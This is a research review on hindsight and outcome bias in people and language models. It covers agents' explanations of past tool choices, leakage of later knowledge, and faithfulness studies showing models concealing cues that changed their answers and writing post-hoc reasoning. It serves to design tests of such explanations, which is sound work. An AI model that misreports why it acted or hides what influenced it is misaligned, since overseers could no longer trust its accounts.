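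The order in which people give their accounts can also matter. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants judged the same scenarios both with and without hindsight. Two weeks later, the researchers asked them to judge the scenarios again as if they didn't know the outcome. Those who had used hindsight in their previous judgment gave the true outcome an average probability of 63%, compared with 54% for those who had set it aside. They seem to have based their new answers partly on their last ones. An agent's last answer stays in its transcript, so the order of an operator's questions could matter there too.

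### Judging a decision by its result

Baron and Hershey asked 20 undergraduates to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have an operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but that killed 8% of patients. The students rated his physician's decision to operate 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched cases, they rated decisions an average of 0.70 points higher when the outcome was a success. Each student rated both versions of every case, and many said they had remembered and repeated their earlier rating, which probably made the effect smaller.

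A later experiment used simple gambles and told participants that a fair roulette wheel decided the results. This made it much harder to believe that the decision maker knew something the participants didn't, as a reader might suspect of the physician. A man chose an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated the choice at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the certain $200 instead, they rated that choice at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. The export agent's choice is much the same, with known odds and a result due to chance. The ratings of the certain $200 suggest that an operator who learned that tool B would have worked last night might think even less of the choice of A.

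Baron and Hershey asked eight of the original 20 students whether they should take outcomes into account. Seven said no and one was unsure, but those seven had still shown the bias. Four of the eight said outcomes had not influenced them, though all four had rated successful decisions higher. People can therefore believe that outcomes should not affect their judgment and fail to recognize when they have.

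Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. The effect was large, at d = 1.10 when the physician decided and 0.77 when the patient did. But most participants, unlike Baron and Hershey's students, thought they should take the outcome into account, so their ratings may partly reflect a different idea of what makes a decision good. The 44 people who rejected the use of outcomes still showed an effect of 0.64, though this estimate is rough because the group was so small.

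Participants also explained their ratings in writing. The outcome strongly affected the ratings, but the researchers classified only 116 of the 705 explanations as appealing to it. Searching an agent's explanation for references to a failure would be a poor test of whether the failure had influenced the explanation.

Neither experiment shows how people evaluate their own decisions. Aiyer and colleagues describe the original work as covering such decisions, but Baron and Hershey wrote that they had not addressed the question. They only speculated that people who judge themselves by results may become "smug in their success or self-reproachful in their failure".

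### How the outcome gets into the account

One explanation for hindsight bias is that people forget their original judgment and have to reconstruct it. *Age differences in hindsight bias* separates two sources of error. Learning the answer can make the original judgment harder to retrieve, and it can also bias the reconstruction towards the answer. Fischhoff and Beyth suggested that people start from what they think now and adjust towards their earlier state of mind, but stop too soon. On this account, someone who remembers their original number exactly doesn't need to reconstruct it, so they should show no bias in recalling it.

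Another explanation is that the outcome changes what people know about the case. According to Roese and Vohs, new information activates and strengthens memories that fit it, while those that don't fit stay inactive. They cite an experiment by Carli in which people read about a romantic encounter, and some also read that it ended in rape. A week later, those who had read this ending misremembered details of the encounter in ways that fitted it. Hindsight can therefore distort people's memory of the evidence as well as their estimate of the outcome's probability.

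In *Hindsight bias in the absence of outcome knowledge*, Kreis, Pachur and Groß tested this explanation with 292 people who estimated the populations of countries and later recalled their estimates. Before the recall, one group saw the correct answers and another saw only the populations of other countries. A third saw the correct numbers but believed they were film budgets, and a fourth saw nothing. Only the first two groups recalled estimates closer to the truth than their original ones, so related knowledge was enough even without the answer. The researchers could not rule out that people had used similar countries as starting points. Still, the result suggests that hiding an outcome from an agent may not be enough to prevent hindsight bias. If the agent's context contains later reports of other customers' exports timing out, those reports might influence its explanation almost as much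 as knowing about its own failure would.

People also look for a story that makes sense of what happened. Roese and Vohs report that the bias is greater when the story is better, and that a surprising outcome increases it only if people find an explanation that resolves the surprise. They also describe Dawes's argument that people looking ahead can accept that many causes might lead to many results, but when looking back they fix on the one result that occurred and search for its cause, which leaves little room for chance. The agent's decision doesn't cause an accidental timeout, but someone could still build a story from the thirty earlier failures in the log.

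Self-esteem and the wish for an orderly world may also contribute to hindsight bias. However, Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found an asymmetry in the size of the effect and took it as a sign that cognitive factors, rather than motives, may be the main cause. If so, an explainer with no self-image to protect might still show the bias.

Written accounts also show hindsight bias, though less consistently than individual judgments do. *Biases in the production and reception of collective knowledge* (Oeberst, von der Beck and colleagues, 2017) compared versions of Wikipedia articles from before and after various events. After disasters, the articles made the event look more foreseeable than the earlier versions had. Articles about elections and other kinds of event showed no such change. The paper also found that reading a biased article increased readers' own hindsight bias. A follow-up by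 the same group, *Wikipedia outperforms individuals when it comes to hindsight bias* (2019), compared Wikipedia with people's own judgments. Wikipedia requires its writers to rely on published sources, which may limit the bias. But sources published after a disaster are usually written to explain it, so writers can follow the rule and still produce a biased article.

### Explaining one's own choices

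None of this research asked people why they had done something. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people often can't answer that question by looking inward. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. No one mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

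In another of their studies, memorising word pairs that included "ocean" and "moon" made people about twice as likely to name Tide when later asked to name a detergent. They explained that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it. Nisbett and Wilson also asked outsiders to predict what would influence people in such situations, and their predictions resembled the participants' own reports. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people mostly explain their behaviour using general ideas about its causes, not private knowledge of the actual cause. Such explanations are right when the real cause is a plausible one.

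In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked people to explain choices they hadn't made. The 120 participants looked at pairs of photographs of women and pointed to the face they found more attractive. The experimenter usually handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked for their reasons, but in three of the 15 rounds used a card trick to hand them the rejected one instead. Participants noticed 13% of the swaps at once, and no more than 26% when the researchers included everyone who claimed afterwards to have suspected something.

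In the other cases, people usually explained why they preferred the face they had turned down. One man said he liked earrings, though the woman he had chosen wore none. As a group, these explanations were about as specific, emotional and confident as explanations of real choices. Of the participants who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would have spotted such a swap. The researchers called the effect choice blindness. Hall and colleagues later found it among supermarket shoppers, who detected no more than a third of the swaps between jams or teas they had just tasted.

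Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the main connection between the two halves of the brain. In *The Integrated Mind* (1978), Gazzaniga and LeDoux described a patient, known as P.S., who had this surgery. They showed a chicken claw to his left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, and a snowy scene to his right. From a set of pictures, his right hand picked a chicken and his left hand a shovel. When they asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere had not seen the snow, so he explained the shovel by the chicken, and he gave no sign of guessing. The case shows that a person can fluently explain an action without access to its cause. It doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary life, because researchers have studied only a few such patients and the connection is intact in a healthy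 brain.

All three findings concern post-hoc rationalization. The shoppers would presumably have denied the influence of position whether or not the stockings later tore. The choice-blindness experiments misled people about which option they had chosen, not about how the choice had worked out. The findings matter for hindsight contamination because they show that an obvious safeguard is missing. If people could reliably see why they had acted, learning the outcome would have little effect on the reasons they gave. But if they infer their reasons afterwards from whatever seems plausible, the outcome can influence what they infer.

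### When people do know their reasons

Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, objected to the standard behind Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion. An experimenter sees the effect of position by comparing how often many people chose each pair. A shopper who makes one choice can't make that comparison, so failing to report the effect doesn't show that the shopper was unaware of their own thinking.

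Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, questioned whether position caused the shoppers' choices. A shopper might examine the stockings from left to right and switch to the next pair whenever it seems at least as good as the last. If the pairs are identical, the shopper ends up with the one on the far right. If they then deny that position mattered, they are describing their reasoning accurately, because they compared quality at each step. This objection doesn't apply to choice blindness, where people cite features that the face they chose lacked.

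Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* that the accuracy of people's reports about their thinking depends on what the researcher asks and when. People can report thoughts they are attending to while working on a problem, and can often recall them soon after. They are much less accurate when asked later why they acted as they did, because they may have to infer causes they never had in mind. By this standard, the best time to ask is during the choice, and afterwards "What were you comparing when you chose?" is a better question than "Why did you choose that?"

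Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) gave some support to this view in *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* They repeated the photograph experiment, but for some choices an expert interviewer guided participants through a detailed description of how they had chosen. Participants detected the swap in 80% of cases after the interview and in roughly a third without it. They evidently had information about their choices that ordinary questioning didn't bring out. However, the interview took skill and time, and it is easier to verify that someone noticed a swapped photograph than that they correctly explained why one face appealed more than another.

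### Remedies tested on people

Telling people to avoid hindsight bias does little. In an experiment described in Yudkowsky's essay *Hindsight bias* (2007), Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) asked mock judges whether a city had been negligent in not guarding against a flood. The city counted as negligent if the foreseeable chance of a flood was above 10%. Of those who knew only what the city had known, 24% thought it should have taken precautions. Of those who knew that a flood had followed, 57% found the city negligent, and 56% still did when explicitly warned about hindsight. Fischhoff wrote in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) that warnings have had no discernible effect, but that helping people reconstruct their earlier perspective might work.

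Asking people to consider how things could have turned out differently has worked better. Slovic and Fischhoff (1977), in *On the Psychology of Experimental Surprises*, told people the result of a scientific study and asked some of them how they would have explained the opposite result. This reduced the bias but did not remove it. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* records a successful replication of the paper's first experiment with 608 people (d = 0.40), but that experiment tested the bias, not the remedy. Arkes and colleagues (1988) asked neuropsychologists to give a reason for each possible diagnosis in a case, including those that had turned out to be wrong, which also reduced the bias.

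Asking people to imagine other ways an event might have ended can increase hindsight bias if they have to come up with too many. In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) asked people to list either two or ten alternative endings. Those asked for ten showed more hindsight bias, apparently because they took the difficulty of the task as a sign that no other ending had been likely.

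Reviewers disagree about how well such methods work. Roese and Vohs conclude that considering other causal explanations can reduce hindsight bias. Guilbault and colleagues found that, compared with other studies, the bias was larger in studies designed to increase it but not smaller in studies designed to reduce it. The two findings are compatible if the average includes many weak interventions, such as warnings. Even so, "consider the opposite" is likely to bring a partial improvement at best.

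Outcome bias may be easier to reduce. Aiyer and colleagues cite work by Sezer and colleagues, who found less of it when they drew evaluators' attention to the decision-maker's intentions before asking for a judgment. Fairly light instructions have also shown promise with people evaluating auditors accused of negligence. These methods give evaluators something other than the result to judge. However, they address judgments of other people, and none of the research above tested whether they make the reasons people give for their own choices more accurate.

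### From people to language models

The explanations based on forgetting assume a stored memory that fades or that the outcome alters. A language model that receives its complete earlier transcript has no such memory. If the transcript includes a 15% failure rate for tool A, that figure is still there after the timeout. The model also processes text in order, so the timeout can't alter the internal states it computes over the earlier text, whereas an ending did alter the memories of Carli's participants. The timeout can only affect how the model uses that text when it writes its answer. An agent with a full record is therefore in the position of Fischhoff's students, who had the whole passage in front of them and still judged its facts differently once they knew the ending.

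An agent without its earlier reasoning is closer to someone who has forgotten a forecast and has to reconstruct it. It also resembles P.S., since it can see what it did but not the notes that led to it. But P.S. had no access to the snowy scene, while the agent may still have the log it used to make its choice. The nearest equivalent to an altered memory is a summary the software writes after the timeout, since the outcome can then change the stored text.

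Models' explanations could also favor a good story, but for a different reason than people's do. Models learn from human writing, which includes accident reports, post-mortems and articles about disasters, most of them written by people who knew the outcome. A model could reproduce the way these accounts turn minor facts into warning signs, even if it has no need to make sense of the world. Similarly, it could write a self-serving or self-critical explanation without having self-esteem, if its training rewarded that kind of answer. These are hypotheses, and experiments on people can't confirm them for models.

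Testers can use the same measurements on AI agents, though the sizes of the human effects don't carry over either. A tester can ask an agent how relevant each line of the log was to its choice, as Fischhoff asked his students about each fact in the passage, and compare the ratings after a success and after a timeout. If the agent rates A's thirty past failures as more relevant after the timeout, its account has shifted in the same way as the students' did.

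## How outcomes change language models' judgments of past decisions

When two friends drive home equally drunk and one hits a pedestrian, people tend to judge that driver more harshly, partly because the accident makes them think an accident was likely all along. Kneer and Skoczeń (2023) studied this effect in people with vignettes (short written cases) that ended either badly or without incident. Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, gave the same vignettes to GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Llama 2 Chat 70b and Gemini Pro. All four models are long out of date, so the results are a historical starting point and only weak evidence of the effect's size today.

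### Four early models

Each model first estimated how likely the bad outcome was, without knowing the ending. The researchers then gave the model the same question and its earlier answer, added an ending, and asked for six ratings. Two were about probability: how likely the bad outcome had been, and how much reason the person in the story had to believe it wouldn't happen. The other four were about recklessness, negligence, blame and punishment.

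In Kneer and Skoczeń's original experiment, the ending affected people's answers to every question except the one about recklessness. The largest effect was d = 0.83. In GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, the ending affected all six ratings, with effects from d = 1.43 to d = 5.97. At d = 5.97, the answers given after a bad ending and after a neutral one hardly overlap. In Gemini Pro, the effect was significant only for the two probability ratings (d = 3.00 and d = 2.70).

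These figures exaggerate the difference between models and people because they are relative to the spread of the answers, and one model answering the same question repeatedly varies less than a group of different people. The average spread was 0.88 for the models and 1.62 for people. With the models' smaller spread, the largest human effect would be about 1.5 instead of 0.83. This correction is rough because the spreads are averages over different ratings. It suggests that the weakest of the models' effects were about as large as the strongest human one, but the difference in spread can't explain a model effect of nearly 6.

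Many answers were also unusable. Out of 100 attempts each, GPT-4 gave 99 valid responses, Claude 2.1 gave 77, Llama 2 gave 54 and Gemini Pro gave 28. Almeida and colleagues suspected that Gemini Pro was not responding to the task properly. Llama 2's two groups of answers already differed before it had seen any ending (d = 0.60), possibly because discarding nearly half of its responses left groups that were not comparable.

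A second experiment showed both endings together and left out the initial estimates. Seeing both endings lets people notice that the conduct was the same. In Kneer and Skoczeń's version, the ending's effect on people's ratings became small, except for blame and punishment. GPT-4 similarly no longer gave significantly different ratings of probability, recklessness or negligence, but still assigned more blame and punishment after the bad ending. In all 99 valid responses, it put the probability of the bad outcome at exactly 50% for both endings. It may have recognised that the two cases were the same, or it may have had no better estimate.

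Claude 2.1 also stopped giving significantly different probabilities for the bad outcome, but its other ratings still depended heavily on the ending. These are the effect sizes (d):

| Claude 2.1's rating | One ending shown | Both endings shown |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to believe that no harm would follow | 5.97 | 1.76 |
| Recklessness | 5.21 | 1.92 |
| Negligence | 5.77 | 1.73 |
| Blame | 4.47 | 6.37 |
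| Punishment | 2.86 | 5.62 |

Showing Llama 2 both endings made every effect larger except the one on its judgment of the person's reasons for believing no harm would follow. Gemini Pro showed no significant differences in this experiment, but only 27 of its responses were valid.

The increase in blame and punishment isn't necessarily an error. Someone can hold that a driver who injures a pedestrian deserves a heavier sentence than an equally drunk driver who gets home safely, and a model can apply that view when it compares the two cases directly. The probability and negligence ratings are better evidence of bias because they concern what the driver could have known before setting off. The contrast between the two experiments supports using a fresh session for every answer in an outcome-swap test.

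### A forecast in view, but no reasons

In the first experiment, the models' earlier estimates were in the context when they gave their final ratings, and the ending still changed their judgments. Fischhoff and Beyth's students misremembered their forecasts, but the models didn't have to rely on memory, so recording an agent's forecast doesn't guarantee that the agent will stick to it. However, nobody asked the models to repeat their forecasts, and if a vignette left the risk open, an accident was some evidence that the risk had been high. The export agent has less justification for revising its estimate, since its log records a 15% failure rate over 200 runs.

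The experiment produced ratings without explanations, because the researchers wanted only numbers and told the models not to explain their reasoning. A change in a verdict doesn't show that the reasons would also have changed. In principle, a model could call a driver more negligent after an accident and still describe the decision to drive in the same words.

One rating, however, comes close to an explanation. The question was how much reason the driver had to believe that nothing would happen, which depends on the driver's evidence at the time. Claude 2.1 showed its largest effect on this question when it saw only one ending. The ending changed its judgment of what someone else had reason to believe, much as knowing the outcome changed the importance that Fischhoff's students gave to facts about the Gurkha war.

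Newer models might behave differently. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They found that 44% of the effects had largely disappeared, 34% had weakened, 16% persisted and 6% had grown stronger. Most of the effects that disappeared were failures of ability, such as miscounting letters. Those that persisted or grew mostly involved preference and judgment, such as a tendency to praise whatever the user prefers. Outcome effects could belong to either group. A model that reasons carefully about probability might stop treating an accident as proof of high risk, but still write the harsher verdict that a reader seems to expect.

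A model may also judge a driver differently from how it would judge itself. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Banaji, 2026) reports five experiments, with more than 5,000 trials, on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models solved problems that required them to update a probability from statistical evidence. They also rated the competence and morality of a hypothetical person who had given the same kind of answer. The models condemned that person for reasoning they had used themselves, and did so more than people do.

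These experiments show that a model can use one standard to reach a judgment and another to evaluate someone else who reaches the same judgment, though they did not test the effect of outcomes. A model that judges the unlucky driver harshly might therefore judge its own choice of tool A leniently. The available information also differs, because a reader of a vignette lacks some of what the driver knew, while an agent with its complete record has all the information it had when it chose.

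### Choosing evidence with the whole case in view

Medical cases allow a different kind of test because what doctors knew at each stage can be separated from what they learned later. Ling (2026), in *From Hindsight to Foresight*, cites Matsuura and colleagues' *Hindsight bias in clinical temporal reasoning* (2026) and Fischhoff's original paper as evidence that access to future information can alter later judgments. Ling's experiment compared the evidence a model gathers step by step with the evidence it selects once it can see everything.

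In the Foresight condition, the model began with a patient's initial complaint and asked for one piece of information at a time. Each request returned at most one new fact. In the Hindsight condition, the model saw all the facts in the case except the correct diagnosis and ranked the six it considered most useful. A fresh call to the model then made a diagnosis from the initial complaint and either the facts obtained so far (Foresight) or the same number of top-ranked facts (Hindsight). Some comparisons included an adjustment for failed requests.

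After three requests, diagnoses based on the Foresight evidence were correct in 33.1% of cases, compared with 73.5% for those based on the three top-ranked facts from Hindsight. With twelve requests, the gap narrowed to 52.5% against 77.3%. Ling names the main model as GPT-5.5 in the body of the paper but as DeepSeek V3.2 in the appendix. On a shared set of 59 cases, all four models tested did better with evidence chosen in hindsight, although for one model the gap could have been due to chance.

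The test that was most likely to help can differ from the test that did help, so the 40-point gap should not be read as a measure of hindsight bias. Suppose a blood test settles the diagnosis in 30% of patients with a certain complaint, and a scan settles it in 5%. A doctor who can order only one of them should order the blood test. If a patient's blood test was normal and their scan showed a tumour, anyone who reads the complete case will correctly rank the scan as the more useful fact, even though the doctor was right to order the blood test first.

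The reader would be wrong to then conclude that the doctor should have ordered the scan first. A model can make a similar mistake when it explains its own past actions. Its explanation can include "The scan turned out to be the decisive result" without error, but if it includes "I ordered the blood test because I overlooked the obvious need for a scan", the result has changed the model's account of its own reasoning.

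Ling acknowledges that hiding the diagnosis "does not remove the information advantage of seeing the realized evidence". The experiment also helps show how much of the gap comes from that advantage. About a quarter of the model's requests were for facts it already had, and another 16% matched no available fact, so three requests produced only 2.09 new facts on average. Limiting the Hindsight condition to the same number of facts in each case lowered its accuracy from 73.5% to 63.0%. Having fewer facts therefore explains about 10 points of the gap, and the other 30 depend on which facts the model had and the order in which it received them.

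Some of those 30 points probably reflect poor questions, since a model can ask better ones without knowing the results. On 200 other cases, an improved method of gathering evidence raised accuracy by 14.5 points over the standard method after 16 requests. But the experiment did not test the best choice a doctor could have made without seeing the results, so it can't show exactly how much of the gap comes from bad questions and how much from the legitimate value of knowing the answers.

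The selection of cases also favoured Hindsight. Ling started with 320 cases, and the main comparison used 181 of them, all of which the model had already diagnosed correctly with the complete information. This shows that the model had the necessary medical knowledge, but it also means the accuracy figures don't describe medical cases in general.

The model ranked facts about a patient by usefulness. It was also not asked to explain its own decisions, such as why it had requested a blood test, and the ranking instructions stated that it did not know which requests it had made in the Foresight condition. To test for hindsight contamination, a researcher would have to give the model its earlier requests and reasoning, vary the result of a later test, and ask each time why it had made those requests.

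*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), an audit of the steps clinical AI systems take toward a diagnosis, describes a way to detect some effects of later information. Every piece of evidence carries a random four-character code. If a model justifies an early decision by citing the code of a test result that was not yet available, it must have used later information, because it could hardly have guessed the code. A separate check compares the justification with the later evidence to distinguish hindsight, where a cited finding appears later in the record, from fabrication, where it appears nowhere.

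The same method would work for the export agent. A tester could put a code on each line of the log and on the timeout message, then look for the timeout's code among the reasons the agent gives for choosing A. The method detects only explicit citations, so it gives a minimum for how often the outcome influences the explanation. An agent that says it "chose A out of habit" cites no code, even if the timeout prompted that explanation.

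### Outcomes learned in training

In all these experiments, the outcome was in the model's context, and the researchers could remove it by leaving out a sentence. But a model trained on news reports and articles about an event may have learned how it ended, even if nothing in the conversation mentions the outcome.

In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to measure how well models set aside their knowledge of later events. It gives the model a cutoff date and asks it to answer as if that date were today. They distinguish memorization, where the model has learned a later fact, from temporal leakage, where it uses that fact in an answer that should not depend on it. They first check whether the model knows the later fact by asking for it without a cutoff. In tasks about predicting a single event, they exclude any question the model fails in this check, because it can't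 leak a fact it never learned.

For an answer made up of n separate claims, the leakage is

L = (1/n) Σ 1(cᵢ ∈ R_post)

where cᵢ is one of the claims, R_post is the set of facts that became verifiable only after the cutoff, and 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. L is therefore the share of claims that depend on later information. If a model lists five facts about Apple as of the end of 2016 and one of them comes from 2019, L is 0.2. For a single prediction, L is either 0 or 1. The score for a whole dataset is the share of questions with any leakage, so the Apple answer would count as one full violation.

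The benchmark applies this measure to four tasks:

- **Stock prices.** The model predicts a large technology company's share price one year ahead. A prediction within 3% of the true price counts as a leak.
- **Unexpected events.** The model gives the date of a disaster, election or sports result that had not yet happened at the cutoff. The correct date counts as a leak, and the only valid response is to decline.
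- **Wikipedia facts.** The model lists facts about a topic. A fact counts as a leak if it is missing from the version of the article closest to the cutoff but appears in the latest one.
- **Research papers.** The model names notable papers in a field. Any paper that first appeared on or after the cutoff counts as a leak.

A model could avoid leakage by giving empty answers, so the benchmark also scores quality on every task except the one about unexpected events. On the Wikipedia task, for example, it measures the share of claims that the older version of the article supports.

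Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with five kinds of prompt. In one, they told the model not to use information from after a cutoff date. In another, they told it to check its answer for such information and try again if it found any. Across the tasks, the models often used later information anyway. This leakage persisted with every model and type of prompt, although for stock prices the rate varied a good deal between prompts. Leakage was greater when the cutoff was closer to the event and when the model had memorized more of the later facts.

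The strength of this evidence depends on the task. A model that gives the exact date of an unforeseeable shipwreck must have known about it. A share price within 3% of the true one could be a good or lucky forecast, as the researchers acknowledge, though they found that their results held at other thresholds. The models are also at least two generations behind current ones. A leaked date or price shows that later knowledge entered a model's answer, not that it changed the model's reasons for a decision. No model in the benchmark had to explain a decision it had made.

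### Why a correct forecast may prove nothing

Leakage also makes it hard to tell whether a model could have foreseen an event. Suppose a model remembers the outcomes of a share m of past events and, for the rest, forecasts correctly with probability s. Its overall accuracy is

a = m + (1 − m)s

A tester observes only a, the share of questions about past events that the model answers correctly. If a is 80% on yes-or-no questions, the model may remember nothing and forecast very well (m = 0, s = 0.8), or it may remember 60% of the outcomes and guess the rest at random (m = 0.6, s = 0.5). These two models would get very different scores on future events. Asking more past questions of the same kind would only measure a more precisely, so the tester needs separate information about m.

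In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Nie (2026) tested three safeguards against hindsight: relying on the developer's stated end date for the training data, asking the model what it remembers, and telling it to answer as of an earlier date. The test used 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, share prices and Federal Reserve decisions from 1999 to 2026. Guessing would have been right about 27% of the time.

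GPT-5 answered 76% of the questions correctly but claimed to know the answer to only 38%. Of the facts it said it didn't know, it got 61% right. Some models instead claimed to know facts from up to seven quarters after their measured knowledge ended. Giving the models a past date removed most of their claims to prior knowledge but didn't change their accuracy. Nie concludes that none of the three safeguards can show that a test on events from a model's training period is free of leaks.

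The result for past dates is the most relevant to explanations. When the models were told to answer as of an earlier date, they presented their answers as predictions, but the answers were as accurate as before. An agent told to "explain your choice as you would have at the time" might likewise stop mentioning the outcome while still being influenced by it, as most of Aiyer and colleagues' participants seem to have done in their written explanations. However, Nie's questions were about facts about the world, so this possibility still needs to be tested.

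Testing models only on recent events can fail to exclude outcomes that predate the end of their training data, as *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) shows. The paper examines models' forecasts of whether late-stage cancer trials would run to completion. The usual check sorts trials by the date their results were posted and tests whether a model does as well on the newest group as on older ones. The models appeared to pass this check. But every trial in the test had reached its primary completion date before the end of Claude's training data, and all but one before the end of GPT-5.5's, so the training data could already show whether a trial had finished, even if its results were posted later. Every model also named most of the trials by their registry identifiers, including those in the newest group.

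The same paper warns about input leakage, in which information recorded after the outcome gets into the material the model is supposed to forecast from. For example, the features describing a trial's original design might include the number of patients finally enrolled. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) investigates a similar problem with case descriptions written after a diagnosis. For the export agent, the equivalent would be a summary that the software wrote after the timeout and stored among the notes from the night before.

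### Consequences for the outcome-swap test

The export agent can't have learned about last night's timeout in training, so this second route doesn't apply in the simplest case. It matters when a tester builds an outcome-swap test from real events. Suppose the tester asks a model to explain a recorded decision to buy a company's shares in early 2023, and says that the shares later rose, says that they fell, or leaves the outcome out. If the model remembers from training that they rose, it knows the outcome even when the tester leaves it out, and the report that they fell contradicts what it learned. A difference between the explanations could then come from the contradiction, the reported outcome or both.

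Invented cases and runs whose outcomes the tester assigns at random avoid this problem. A tester who has to use real events should date each one by when its outcome could first have become known. The tester should also ask the model for the outcome directly, without a cutoff date, as Liu and colleagues do, and discard the case if the model answers correctly. A wrong answer is less conclusive, because a model that can't recall a share price may still know that the company had a good year.

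Switching to a newer model can also introduce hindsight through training. An agent that bought shares a year ago could not have known what would happen to them. If its operator later asks a newer model to explain the purchase, that model may have learned the result in training, and deleting the result from the transcript won't remove that knowledge.

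## Whether models' accounts of their own behaviour match its causes

Even before it learns the result of an action, a language model can misreport why it acted. If the export agent would already have given a false reason on the night itself for choosing tool A, a different answer after the timeout may only replace one false reason with another. The no-outcome condition in an outcome-swap test provides a baseline, and research on faithfulness gives some idea of how accurate that baseline is likely to be.

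Researchers have three main ways of studying whether a model's explanation of its behaviour matches the causes. They plant a cue in a question and check whether the explanation mentions it, read or alter the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text), or compare what the model tells the user with its earlier reasoning trace. Most of the experiments use exam-style questions instead of actions, and often the explanation they study is the reasoning trace itself. They therefore provide only indirect evidence about whether an agent's later account of a tool call is accurate.

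### Planting a cue

In a cue test, a researcher asks a model the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint that favours one answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful explanation should mention it. In an early cue test, Turpin and colleagues (2023) arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always option A. Models then leaned towards A on new questions and gave convincing reasons that didn't mention the pattern. Chen and colleagues (2025) gave hints to reasoning models, which developers train to reason at length before answering. The rate at which these models acknowledged hints they had used was often below 20%.

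Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) found the same kind of omission without planting anything in the prompt. A model might answer "yes" when asked whether the film *Taal* came out later than *Puratchikkaaran*, and "yes" again when asked whether *Puratchikkaaran* came out later than *Taal*. Something other than the release dates must have determined at least one answer, but the model's reasoning attributed both to the dates.

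It takes some care to infer that a model concealed a cue, because models also change their answers at random. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?*, correct for this when they measure how far cues move a model's answers. For a single question, their score comes to

(p − q) / (1 − q)

where p is how often an answer given with the cue differs from one given without it, and q is how often two answers given without the cue differ from each other. If p is 50% and q is 20%, the score is 0.375.

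The correction doesn't extend to their measure of concealment. For that measure, GPT-4.1-mini is told that the cue caused each changed answer, and it judges whether the model used the cue without saying so. In the example above, around two fifths of the changed answers might have changed without the cue, and an explanation that omits the cue would be correct in those cases.

One of the paper's illustrations has a related problem. A model given a hint on a competition maths question stated an answer at once and then set out the steps. Yang and colleagues present this as a rationalization that the hint encouraged. Giving the answer first is suspicious, but the answer was right. The run without the hint hit its length limit before reaching any answer, so it can't show that the hint changed the answer.

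An explanation that omits a cue can still be partly true. Suppose a colleague's remark inclines the export agent towards tool A, and the agent then reads the log and finds that A has the better record. An explanation that cites only the log correctly names one cause but omits the other. A cue test would count it as a failure, so a disclosure rate below 20% doesn't mean that 80% of what models write about their reasons is false.

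### Answers that come before the reasoning

If a model has settled on an answer before it writes any reasoning, the written reasoning can't have produced that answer. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for such early answers inside five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. They used four sets of two-choice questions, such as whether a sentence about sport was plausible or whether a conclusion followed from its premises.

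Researchers first tested whether the models needed their reasoning. For each of the 20 combinations of model and task, they took 50 correct answers, replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis and had the model answer again. In 18 combinations, no more than 20% of the answers changed. Inserting reasoning with a misleading mistake had a larger effect, changing more than half of every model's answers to questions about anachronisms. The models could often answer without their own reasoning, but they tended to follow bad reasoning when it appeared in their transcript. An agent that has wrongly admitted to being careless could be misled by its own admission in the same way.

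Next, Cox and colleagues recorded the activations at the last token before the reasoning began. They averaged these over the questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted one average from the other:

w = μ_yes − μ_no

The result, w, is a direction in the space of activations. For each new question, they predicted the answer from how closely the activations lined up with w. They scored these predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case ranks above a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect prediction would score 1. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B, the largest of the five models:

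| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUC of early prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Social acceptability | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Sports | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

Early prediction worked best on the tasks where reasoning helped least. On logical deduction, where reasoning helped most, the other four models scored only 0.69 to 0.78. Models seem to work out some answers as they write, and in those cases the trace is more likely to be part of the cause of the answer.

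A direction can predict an answer without influencing it, so the researchers also pushed the activations along w while the model was writing:

x̃ = x + αw

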